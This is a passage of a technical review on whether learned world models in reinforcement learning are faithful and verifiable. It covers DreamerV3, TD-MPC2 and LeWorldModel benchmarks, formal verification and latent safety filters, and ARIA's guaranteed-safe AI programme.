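$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2},$$

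where $\bar z_H$ is the average code over all episodes. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average code, and a negative score means that it does worse. Since a model can also score well by encoding very little, the two researchers trained separate small networks, called probes, to recover physical quantities such as angles and speeds from the codes.

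They tested these measures by deliberately adding errors to a planner that used the true CartPole simulator. When they added noise to the dynamics, reward and LRC both fell, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly. Probes therefore can't detect bad dynamics. When they added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed but reward sometimes stayed high. A low LRC is evidence that a model is unfaithful, but it does not prove that planning with that model will fail.

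### High rewards and poor predictions on CartPole

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum (whose state is three numbers), swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole, five numbers) and reaching a target with a two-link arm (six numbers). They trained each system four times on the true states and four times on images, then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions chosen to cover a wide range of states. On CartPole, the versions trained on true states did well.

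| System trained on true states | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |

With images, DreamerV3's score at 10 steps fell to 63.8% and TD-MPC2's to 29.6%, although the controllers trained along with these models could still solve the tasks. A variant of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities at the start earned a reward of 865, but its LRC at 30 steps was only 5.0%, and its predictions at that horizon were hardly better than guessing the average code. LeWorldModel, by contrast, scored 96.7% at 10 steps from images but earned a reward of only 151.

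The test conditions favour LeWorldModel. Half of its training data came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour. Unfamiliar situations may therefore explain some of their low scores, as in He and colleagues' experiments, but probably not all of them, since the versions trained on true states scored above 95% on the same kind of episode. According to the paper's abstract, none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. The results from images fit that claim, but LeWorldModel trained on true states was nearly a counterexample on CartPole.

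Other work on the same systems has found mixed results. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2's predictions for a pendulum agree with the simulator under some conditions, most consistently at ten steps. *world2vec* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that LeWorldModel had an LRC of 95.2% over one second on the two-link arm, but earned a reward of only 21 and reached 14.7% of goals 25 steps ahead.

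LeWorldModel's low rewards may come partly from its planner. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that the planner scores a plan by where it ends, but the agent carries out only the first part before planning again. Scoring plans at the end of that first part restored performance on a block-pushing task and a two-room navigation task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had already improved the planning on CartPole when they measured the reward of 151. They replaced the original score with the distance to the goal summed over the whole plan, and they used the best of several planners.

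### Missing velocities and tangled observations

The probes recovered positions well from most models but velocities less accurately, especially from models trained on images, which have to infer speeds from successive images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore retrained the image-based CartPole systems with the true velocities added to the encoder's input. In the next table, 100% is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

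| System trained on images | LRC at 10 steps, before and after adding velocities | Velocity error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8%, 37.9% | 9.5%, 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, three images | 29.6%, 80.8% | 11.5%, 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2, one image | 27.7%, 79.5% | 130.6%, 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel, three images | 96.7%, 99.6% | 10.2%, 1.3% |
| LeWorldModel, one image | 79.4%, 99.3% | 130.4%, 1.3% |

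A lack of velocity information explains much of TD-MPC2's weakness at ten steps. Adding velocities did not help DreamerV3, possibly because its encoder received them but its dynamics predictor did not. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, and LeWorldModel's rose only from 151 to 178 when it received three images. The two researchers suggest that good predictions over 30 steps are not enough to plan a complete swing-up, which takes longer.

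Another experiment removed the problem of missing information by giving LeWorldModel the five true state numbers instead of images. The numbers first passed through up to three fixed mixing layers, which were invertible and so lost no information. LeWorldModel solved the task with no mixing or one layer, and failed with two or three. The probe's position errors were small in every case, at about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two.

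This result bears on the assumptions behind the provable algorithms. The mixed observations are decodable by construction, and a network of ordinary size can probably approximate the inverse of two small layers, so realizability very likely holds too, at least approximately. The training data also include both random and expert behaviour. That leaves training itself as the suspected weakness, and the theorems assume it succeeds when they refer to an oracle. The combination locks could not expose this weakness because a linear function can undo their mixing.

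### Testing the effects of actions

A planner needs to know what difference an action makes. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, July 2026) proposes a test that compares a model's predictions of physical quantities with the simulator's results under the same actions. The test trains a probe to read quantities such as a robot's speed from the model's codes. The model then predicts several steps ahead, and the test measures the difference between the probe's reading of the prediction and the simulator's outcome, which Vakalis calls the operator error.

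In August, Vakalis's *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reported this error for five published versions of TD-MPC2 of different sizes. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, versions with larger operator errors tended to earn less reward (rank correlation −0.90). All five had small, nearly equal errors in predicting reward, but the largest, with 317 million parameters, had the worst operator error and a collapsed return.

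A rank correlation of −0.90 among five items means that the two orderings are exact opposites except for one swapped pair of neighbours. About 4% of random orderings (5 of 120) would be at least that close to opposite. The five versions also share one training recipe and one task. Vakalis therefore calls the finding a flag, not a rule for choosing a model.

The operator error does not show whether a model lacks the information or predicts its change wrongly. Vakalis separates the two with a matched-intervention audit, which has three gates:

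1. The probe must be able to read the quantity of interest, such as the cheetah's speed, from the codes of real observations.
2. The simulator runs the chosen actions for five steps, and the probe must be able to detect their real effect in the codes of the real outcome.
3. The model imagines the same five steps. The audit compares the imagined effect with the real one, with a prediction of no effect, and with the probe's reading of the real outcome.

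The third result counts only if the model passes the first two gates. Three LeWorldModel checkpoints passed both on the cheetah task but did badly on the third test. The table below gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in real effects that the readings account for. A negative value means the readings predict worse than assuming no effect. The PreJEPA models predict features from a large pretrained image encoder, and Finger Spin is a task where a simulated finger spins an object.

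| Task and models | $R^2$ of effects read from real outcomes | $R^2$ of imagined effects | Clearly worse than predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModels | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModels | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

The squared errors of the cheetah LeWorldModels were four to seven times as large as those of a model that predicts no effect. In all eleven models, the probe predicted real effects less accurately from the imagined outcome than from the real one, but the severe failure appeared in only four. The evidence is weakest for the cheetah LeWorldModels, because the probe explained at most a fifth of the variation in real effects even when it read the real outcome.

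The same cheetah LeWorldModels had done well on the coarser test, with an operator error of 0.384 against 0.840 for a TD-MPC2 model trained on the task. The two results are compatible because a model can predict an outcome almost correctly and still get the action's effect quite wrong. Suppose the cheetah is running at 8.0 metres per second, an action speeds it up to 8.1, and the model predicts 7.8. An error of 0.3 is small when speeds range from 0 to 10. But the real effect is +0.1 and the predicted effect is −0.2, which has the wrong sign and is twice as large, so a planner that relied on such predictions would choose actions badly.

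Vakalis found such a distortion in the codes. The imagined change in the whole code pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the imagined change that carries the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so a check on the whole code would have missed the problem. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, propose a related diagnosis, that world models tend to continue a motion without representing the forces that shape it.

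Engineers often train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. In the five PreJEPA models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy. It was 0.03 for random actions, so disagreement was useless as a warning where one was most likely to be needed. Vakalis found correlations of 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations.

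The audit is so far inconclusive for the best-known systems. Three independently trained TD-MPC2 models failed one of the first two gates in every test, and the work on DreamerV3 covered only the first gate. As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the audit or replied to it. The July preprint is by the same researcher, so it is not an independent confirmation.

### Why capable agents must encode a world model

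Against these measurements stands a theorem that seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume a finite set of states that the agent can see, fixed transition probabilities, and some way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in a row, and for each one its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An algorithm can then recover every transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

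$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals. For the robot in the ten-room building, one goal might be to turn left and then get through a certain door at least 85 times in 100 tries, or to turn right and then get through it fewer than 85 times. A competent robot chooses the more likely option, so its first turn shows whether it treats the door as working more or less than 85% of the time. Repeating this with other numbers narrows the estimate.

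The bound is tight only for very long goals. The robot's wheels slip one time in ten, so $P(1-P) = 0.09$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 10 sub-goals, the error can be as large as 0.15, which is more than the slip rate. Reducing it to 0.01 takes goals with about 2,000 sub-goals. An agent can also pass the test without knowing about rare transitions. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

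They tested the idea on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof covers only environments that the agent sees fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

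*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers a world model from Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of the long-run reward that follows each action. Suppose an action can lead to three rooms, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under one goal, and the agent values the action at 0.5. The action might always lead to the middle room, or to each of the other two half the time. The agent's value for the same action under a second goal, for which only the middle room is worth anything, shows which is the case. With enough goals, only one set of transition probabilities fits all the values. In a finite environment with randomness, the general result requires as many goals as states, while without randomness a single goal is almost always enough.

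Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate world model from an agent trained on only four goals, each a position for a two-link arm to reach. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the world model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model performed almost optimally on new goals, including reaching a given speed, although the agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward encoded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The agent received the arm's true angles and speeds, so the experiment does not test whether an agent that learns from images would encode its environment as accurately.

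### How both findings can hold

LRC and the matched-intervention audit test the dynamics network, the part of the system that its designers call the world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem, however, is about the policy, and Letcher and colleagues recover a model from a value function. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 have policy and value networks as well as a dynamics network. Much of what they learned about CartPole may be stored in the policy and value networks, which could then compensate for a poor dynamics network, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider themselves suggest. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network, which may be one reason it earned so little reward from images.

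The theorem also assumes competence at many long goals, whereas each DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agent in the CartPole experiments trained on a single task. Such an agent needs to predict only what matters for that task and the situations it meets, so it need not know how the pole moves after random pushes. In Letcher and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the four goals led the agent towards an accurate model of the whole arm. A theorem of this kind guarantees only that the knowledge exists, not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues note about their own result.

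The explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these studies extracted a model from the policy or value network of an agent whose latent dynamics they had also measured. One could test it by applying Letcher and colleagues' method to TD-MPC2's value network on CartPole and comparing the recovered dynamics with those of the dynamics network. With a single reward, however, many models may fit the values equally well.

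The evidence covers about eight simulated environments, nearly all with a handful of state variables, and most of the models are small. The one large model, the 317-million-parameter TD-MPC2, did worst, but five dependent data points cannot show that its size was the cause. The correlations between model error and reward do not show that fixing a model would raise its reward, and adding velocities to TD-MPC2 greatly improved its predictions without changing its reward much. The audit needs a simulator that can restart from the same state with different actions, which limits it to fairly simple environments. LRC needs only recorded observations and actions, so researchers could compute it for a model such as Dreamer 4, whose predictions matter across thousands of hours of Minecraft.

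## Attempts to verify agents through a learned latent model

Scores such as latent rollout consistency measure a model's prediction error on a set of test episodes. A safety engineer needs a guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that a robot drives down the stairs. Some researchers try to get one by compressing the environment into a finite model that a program can analyse completely. Others replace the camera with a neural network and calculate every image it could produce. A third approach is to train a filter that overrides dangerous actions.

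### Distilling a policy into a finite model

A model checker is a program that calculates the probability of an event, such as a crash, in a decision process with finitely many states. It needs every transition probability as input, and a deep-learning agent usually supplies none. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, proposed learning the missing model from the agent's behaviour. Given a trained policy, their method learns an encoder that assigns each state one of finitely many codes, the transition probabilities between codes, and a distilled policy that imitates the original but chooses actions from the code alone. The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so an engineer has to deploy that policy instead of the original.

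This first version was hard to train because the encoder tended to collapse. It also predicted the bits of the next code independently. Suppose the agent moves to a goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise. A model that predicts the "goal" bit and the "unsafe" bit independently assigns a probability of one quarter to the agent being at the goal and unsafe at once, which never happens.

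*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) fixed both problems. Its method predicts each bit from the ones before it, and its training objective includes the model's one-step errors in reward and next code, the two errors that Deep SPI controls. The new method also distilled policies up to ten times faster.

### A CartPole guarantee, step by step

CartPole shows where the method relies on proof and where it relies on samples.

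1. Delgrange and colleagues train an ordinary deep-learning policy. It sees four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) instead of an image.
2. The encoder turns the four numbers into nine bits, which allows 512 codes. Some of the bits copy labels such as "unsafe" from the environment, so a safe state and an unsafe one can never share a code.
3. Training fits the transition probabilities and the distilled policy.
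4. The researchers run the distilled policy in the simulator and compare the model's predictions with what happens. This gives upper limits on two average errors, which hold with a chosen probability. The limit on the reward error $L_R$ is 0.005, and the limit on the transition error $L_P$ is 0.400. $L_P$ is the average distance between the predicted and the actual distribution of the next code, on a scale from 0 to 1.
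5. A program calculates the chance of failure in the latent model by value iteration, which works backwards from the failure states. The result is 0.032.
6. A theorem limits how much the environment can differ from the latent model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[d(s,\phi(s))\big] \le \frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between a state and its code $\phi(s)$ across a family of properties that includes the chance of failure, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The average is over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run.

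Step 4 is an estimate from samples, step 5 is a calculation, and step 6 is a proof. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the process is ergodic, meaning it settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Delgrange and colleagues argue that episodic tasks are ergodic because each episode ends in a restart.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side for CartPole is $(0.005 + 0.99 \times 0.400)/0.01$, or about 40. An estimated probability of failure can't be off by more than 1, so the theorem provides no information here. The next table repeats the calculation for all five environments, using the losses that Delgrange and colleagues report.

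| Environment | State variables | Codes | Limit on $L_P$ | Failure value in the model | Bound on the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 39 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 68 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 56 |

With a discount of 0.99, one-step errors add up over roughly 100 steps. To keep the error in the failure value below 0.05, $L_P$ would have to be about 0.0005, which is 260 times smaller than the best limit in the table. More test episodes would sharpen the estimate of $L_P$ but would not make the model more accurate.

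The true errors are probably much smaller than these bounds. The return predicted by the model differed from the measured return by 0.04 in LunarLander, but by 3.7 in CartPole and 4.3 in Pendulum. Delgrange and colleagues use the losses as a confidence measure for choosing among models, which can work even when the bound is above 1.

The failure values are also discounted, so a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a failure. CartPole's value of 0.032 could therefore mean that the agent fails immediately in 3% of episodes, or that it fails at step 200 in 24% of them.

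A separate inequality for two states that share a code multiplies the bound by $1/\xi(s_1) + 1/\xi(s_2)$, where $\xi(s)$ is how often the distilled policy visits state $s$. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in each state, the factor is 2,000. A good policy usually visits dangerous states rarely, so the guarantee is weakest for the states that matter most to safety.

Delgrange and colleagues also found the method laborious for distilling policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

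### Verification while the agent learns

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a verifier run such checks on the agent's world model throughout training instead of once at the end. The agent would also keep updating its estimate of the model's error. A program would derive the reward from a logical specification, such as "deliver the package and never hit anyone". For a new environment, a language model would write a small program in a formal modelling language to serve as a temporary world model. The verifier would return counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program.

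In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appear in the training data. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the agent has enough data about it. This is the coverage problem again, and Delgrange proposes measuring coverage as the agent operates, then planning less far ahead or collecting more data where coverage is low.

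The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange writes that current estimators of a model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Neither assumption holds while a policy is changing, so the plan depends on an estimator that does not exist yet. The temporary programs have the same problem. If the language model writes a program in which the shortcut is clear 99% of the time, the verifier can prove from it that the risk of a collision is below 1%. If forklifts actually block the shortcut half of the time, the proof is still correct for the program but does not bound the risk in the real warehouse, and only data from the warehouse can reveal the error.

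### Replacing the camera with a network

The distillation experiments used the true state variables. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, consider a controller that sees images. The engineer knows the equations of motion and lacks a formula only for the camera. They therefore train a network that generates the image for a given physical state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of its pole. This "world model" does not learn the dynamics, and it maps states to images, the reverse of a decoder in the theorists' sense.

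Earlier work used a generative adversarial network, which generates images from a state and a random vector, so each state can produce many images. To cover everything the camera might show, a verifier has to consider a range of random vectors, but the vector has no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range is right. With a wide range, the image sets become too large for the analysis to rule anything out. On MountainCar, the verifier returned the same result for every starting region when it used this generator. Geng and colleagues removed the random vector, so each state produces exactly one image.

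They trained the network on 10,000 pairs of states and images. The loss is the sum of two errors. The first is the pixel difference between the generated and real images, with more weight on dark areas because the objects in these scenes are darker than the background. The second is the difference between the controller's actions on the two images.

The verifier then follows a whole set of states. It describes the set by a centre, some directions in which the state may vary, and linear limits on how far. It can compute exactly how a network's linear layers transform this set. At each nonlinear unit, it uses a slightly larger set with straight edges. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the verifier allows any output between the true value and the line $(x+1)/2$. At $x = 0$, it allows outputs up to 0.5, although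 the true output is 0. The resulting set may be too large, but it never omits a possible outcome.

The image network maps a set of states to a set of images, and the controller maps those images to a set of actions. The equations of motion then turn the states and actions into a set of next states. After 20 rounds, the verifier checks whether every state in the resulting set lies inside the goal, which for CartPole means a pole within 12 degrees of upright. Geng and colleagues divided CartPole's starting positions and angles into 3,600 cells and repeated the calculation for each, which took 2.3 hours on 64 processor cores.

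### Carrying the result over to the real images

The proof so far covers only a system with an artificial camera. To draw a conclusion about the real camera, Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. They start the real and artificial systems from the same random states and record the largest gap between the two trajectories over the 20 steps.

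Suppose there are 99 such gaps, sorted by size. A new run from the same distribution of starting states is equally likely to have any rank among the resulting 100, so its gap is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap with probability at least 95%. This holds whatever the networks are, provided the runs are exchangeable, which means that the new run and the recorded ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. The verifier then widens its final set by that 95th gap and checks the goal again.

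The next table shows what is lost in this step. The last two columns give the share of successful cells that the verifier could certify. A cell counts as successful if all 100 sampled starts reached the goal with real images.

| Task | 95% limit on the gap | Certified before widening | Certified after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
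| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Every certified cell passed the check with real images. (Geng and colleagues sometimes describe their scores as if a positive result meant an unsafe cell, but under that reading widening the sets could not lower the last column.) The drop for CartPole follows from the size of the goal. Twelve degrees is 0.209 radians, and subtracting 0.093 leaves 0.116 radians, or 6.7 degrees, so the verifier has to show that the pole ends up in little more than half of the permitted range.

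The 95% applies to a start drawn at random from the whole distribution, not to each cell. Geng and colleagues report one limit per task, which suggests that they calibrated on starts from all cells together. If so, the 5% of starts that break the limit could all lie in the same 180 cells, while the verifier certified at most about 470 cells. The check with real images gives no sign of this, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. They also widened only the final set, so the guarantee covers where the cart is at step 20 but not at earlier steps.

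The laboratory announced in the University of Florida's *New preprint* notice that it had transferred guarantees to the real image-based system. Geng and colleagues have since revised the paper under the title *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They now say that their certificates hold only for the system with the artificial camera, and they leave the transfer to future work.

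The revision also lets all four state variables of CartPole vary at the start, where the original varied two. With an improved way of dividing the starting region, the verifier certified about 92% of it in 800 seconds. On a four-variable braking system, it certified 44%. Most of the looseness came from the image and controller networks, whose share grew with the size of the starting region. Splitting the region into smaller pieces reduces the looseness, but halving every side creates 16 pieces with four variables and 256 with eight.

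A deterministic camera is also a strong assumption, because each latent state then emits only one image, whereas in a block MDP it emits many. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes treating the camera as a generative model that can produce a bounded range of images per state. The designer then has to decide what range of variation to cover, a problem Geng and colleagues avoided. They themselves expect difficulty with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

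### Safety filters in latent space

The methods so far require either a short list of codes or known equations of motion. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura et al., 2025) presents a method that requires neither. It starts from a pretrained world model and trains a classifier that gives each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. The designer only has to label observations as failures or not, so the method can handle failures that are hard to describe in equations.

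Avoiding failures takes more than recognising them, because an agent may already be unable to stop. Control engineers handle this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the worst score that the agent will meet if it does its best from now on. In its simplest form, this value $V$ satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(\hat f(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction of the next latent state. Imagine a robot heading for a staircase, with the distance to the edge in metres as its score. At each step it can cut its speed by one metre per step before it moves. At a distance of 3 metres and a speed of 3, it moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops exactly at the edge, so $V = 0$. At a distance of 2 metres and the same speed, it goes a metre over the edge, so $V = -1$ although nothing has gone wrong yet.

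The filter lets the normal policy act as long as its chosen action leads to a state with a high enough value. Otherwise, the filter takes the action with the highest value instead. If $\ell$ and $\hat f$ are exact and the equation is solved exactly, the filter provably prevents every avoidable failure.

None of these conditions holds in latent space. The score and the dynamics are learned, and Nakamura and colleagues also approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning in imagination, because a table of its values would be too large. In one of their experiments the latent state has 544 dimensions, so a table with only two points per dimension would have about $10^{164}$ entries. Nothing bounds the error of the learned $V$.

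The encoder can also discard information the filter needs. Suppose it records the robot's distance from the stairs but not its speed. A robot 2 metres away at a speed of 1 can stop at once, but it has the same code as a faster robot at that distance that is about to fall, so no filter that reads only the code can treat them differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found on CartPole that world models that learn from single images lose velocities in this way. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that filters fail when the latent state lacks safety-relevant information.

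### Unfamiliar situations and calibrated thresholds

A world model can also predict a safe outcome in a situation that its training data do not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds an ensemble of small networks that each predict the next latent state. The filter treats a situation as unfamiliar when the networks disagree by more than a threshold, which is set by conformal prediction on whole trajectories. How well this works depends on whether disagreement rises where the prediction errors do. In Vakalis's five PreJEPA models, disagreement rose with error for a trained policy's actions but not for random ones.

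*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adapts to a world model's prediction errors during operation. It compares each prediction with what happens next, uses the recent errors to estimate a range of plausible latent states, and plans for the worst outcome in that range. It was safer than existing filters in simulation and on hardware. But it reacts only after the model has begun to make errors, and its developers state that it offers no formal guarantee.

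They also identify a flaw in the calibration step of such filters. Conformal prediction requires the trajectories in operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and the filter itself can break this condition. If the calibration data contain no hard braking, for example, the calibration does not cover the trajectories that result when the filter orders the robot to brake hard. A designer could record the filter's interventions and calibrate on those, but any later change to the filter would alter the interventions and require a new calibration.

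When exchangeability holds, calibration can limit how often the filter accepts a failure. Suppose the designer has 99 recorded failures, each with a safety score from the filter. If the filter accepts only situations that score above the 95th-lowest of these, it will accept a new failure of the same kind with probability at most 5%. But it will also refuse every safe situation with a lower score. If the latent state mixes safe and unsafe situations, the designer can meet the 5% limit only by refusing almost everything.

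*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* studies this price on a visual navigation task. It compares three ways of using the safety labels, at the same calibrated error level:

- training a classifier or projection on top of a frozen world model
- adding the labels to the world model's own training loss
- training a separate encoder on the labels alone, next to the world model

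Adding labels to the world model's loss can make the latent state keep safety information that prediction alone would discard, but the designer must know the relevant failures before training. The designer can add a new filter to a frozen model later, but the filter can use only what the model already encodes.

### The size of the problems verified so far

The next table sets these methods beside DreamerV3.

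| Work | State that the method analyses | Tasks | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs | 512 to 16,384 codes | 5 control tasks with 2 to 8 state variables | exact values for the latent model, with a sampled bound on its error |
| Deterministic world models | 2 physical variables, 4 in the revision | 3 control tasks over 20 steps, and a braking task in the revision | proof for the artificial camera, with a 95% statement about the real one in the first version |
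| Latent safety filters | 544 numbers in one experiment | driving a car, among others | learned value without an error bound |
| DreamerV3 | 8,192 recurrent numbers plus sampled variables | more than 150 tasks, with up to 36,000 steps per episode | benchmark scores |

Geng and colleagues' images have 9,216 pixels, close to the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour image, so image size is not the main obstacle. But their network generates each image from just two numbers, so the verifier has to track variation in only a few directions. The camera network and controller are also small, with about 68,000 parameters together by a count of the layers in the revised paper, compared with at least 12 million in DreamerV3.

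The largest model that Delgrange and colleagues checked has 14 bits of latent state, while ten of DreamerV3's sampled variables hold 60. A program that examined a billion combinations of those ten variables per second would need more than 30 years to look at each one once, and value iteration looks at each one many times. A latent safety filter can run on a state of this size because it evaluates only the latent states that the agent encounters, but it relies on a value function whose errors nobody has bounded.

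## Consequences for guaranteed-safe AI proposals

Latent safety filters have no error bound, but proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim to provide a numerical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define what such a guarantee requires.

### World model, specification and verifier

In their definition, a world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O \times S)\big),$$

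which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The set has one member if the designer knows the odds, and many if the odds themselves are unknown, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. A safety specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the policy drives the robot down the stairs. The verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls within permitted limits, which Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set by collective deliberation.

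Suppose the robot in the ten-room building passes an open stairwell once per episode, and one in ten wheel slips there ends in a fall. If the designer knows only that the slip rate is between 5% and 15%, the risk of a fall is between 0.5% and 1.5% per episode, and a sound verifier reports 1.5%.

The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate, allowing everything the world might do and perhaps more. A learned model with gaps in its training data does not meet this requirement.

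Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with red-teaming and randomised tests at the lower and middle levels. They think strong guarantees need a verifier at one of the top three levels. These are a test that covers a known share of the state space in finite time, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and such a limit with a proof short enough for people to read.

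### Where trained simulators stand

They also rank strategies for building the world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column of this table adds the nearest system or proposal from this field.

| Level | World model | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | a policy that PPO trains on images |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | DreamerV3, MuZero, TD-MPC2, LeWorldModel |
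| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested by the credence it gives to models from the scientific literature | Bayesian learning of scientific theories |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | a program that a language model writes and engineers check |
| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | a proposal so far |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | a proof that an algorithm is correct for all inputs |

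A Level 1 model may still predict better than a Level 3 model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this trade-off in models of human behaviour, which they doubt can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

Some verified systems fall between levels. Delgrange and colleagues' distilled models give the verifier an explicit table of transition probabilities, but most of the bits in their codes have no assigned meaning, so a domain expert could hardly audit the models. Geng and colleagues combined known equations of motion with a learned camera model, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow such mixtures.

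A latent model also makes the specification harder to write. "Never enter the stairwell" refers to a place, and MuZero's hidden state need not record places, so the designer needs another learned component to recognise the stairwell from the hidden state. That component makes its own errors.

### What ARIA plans

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA described the programme's original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced nine research teams for applications in safety-critical sectors (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

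Frontier models then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning, for which it had set aside £18 million, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The agency later dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on problems from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not say that modelling physical systems proved too hard.

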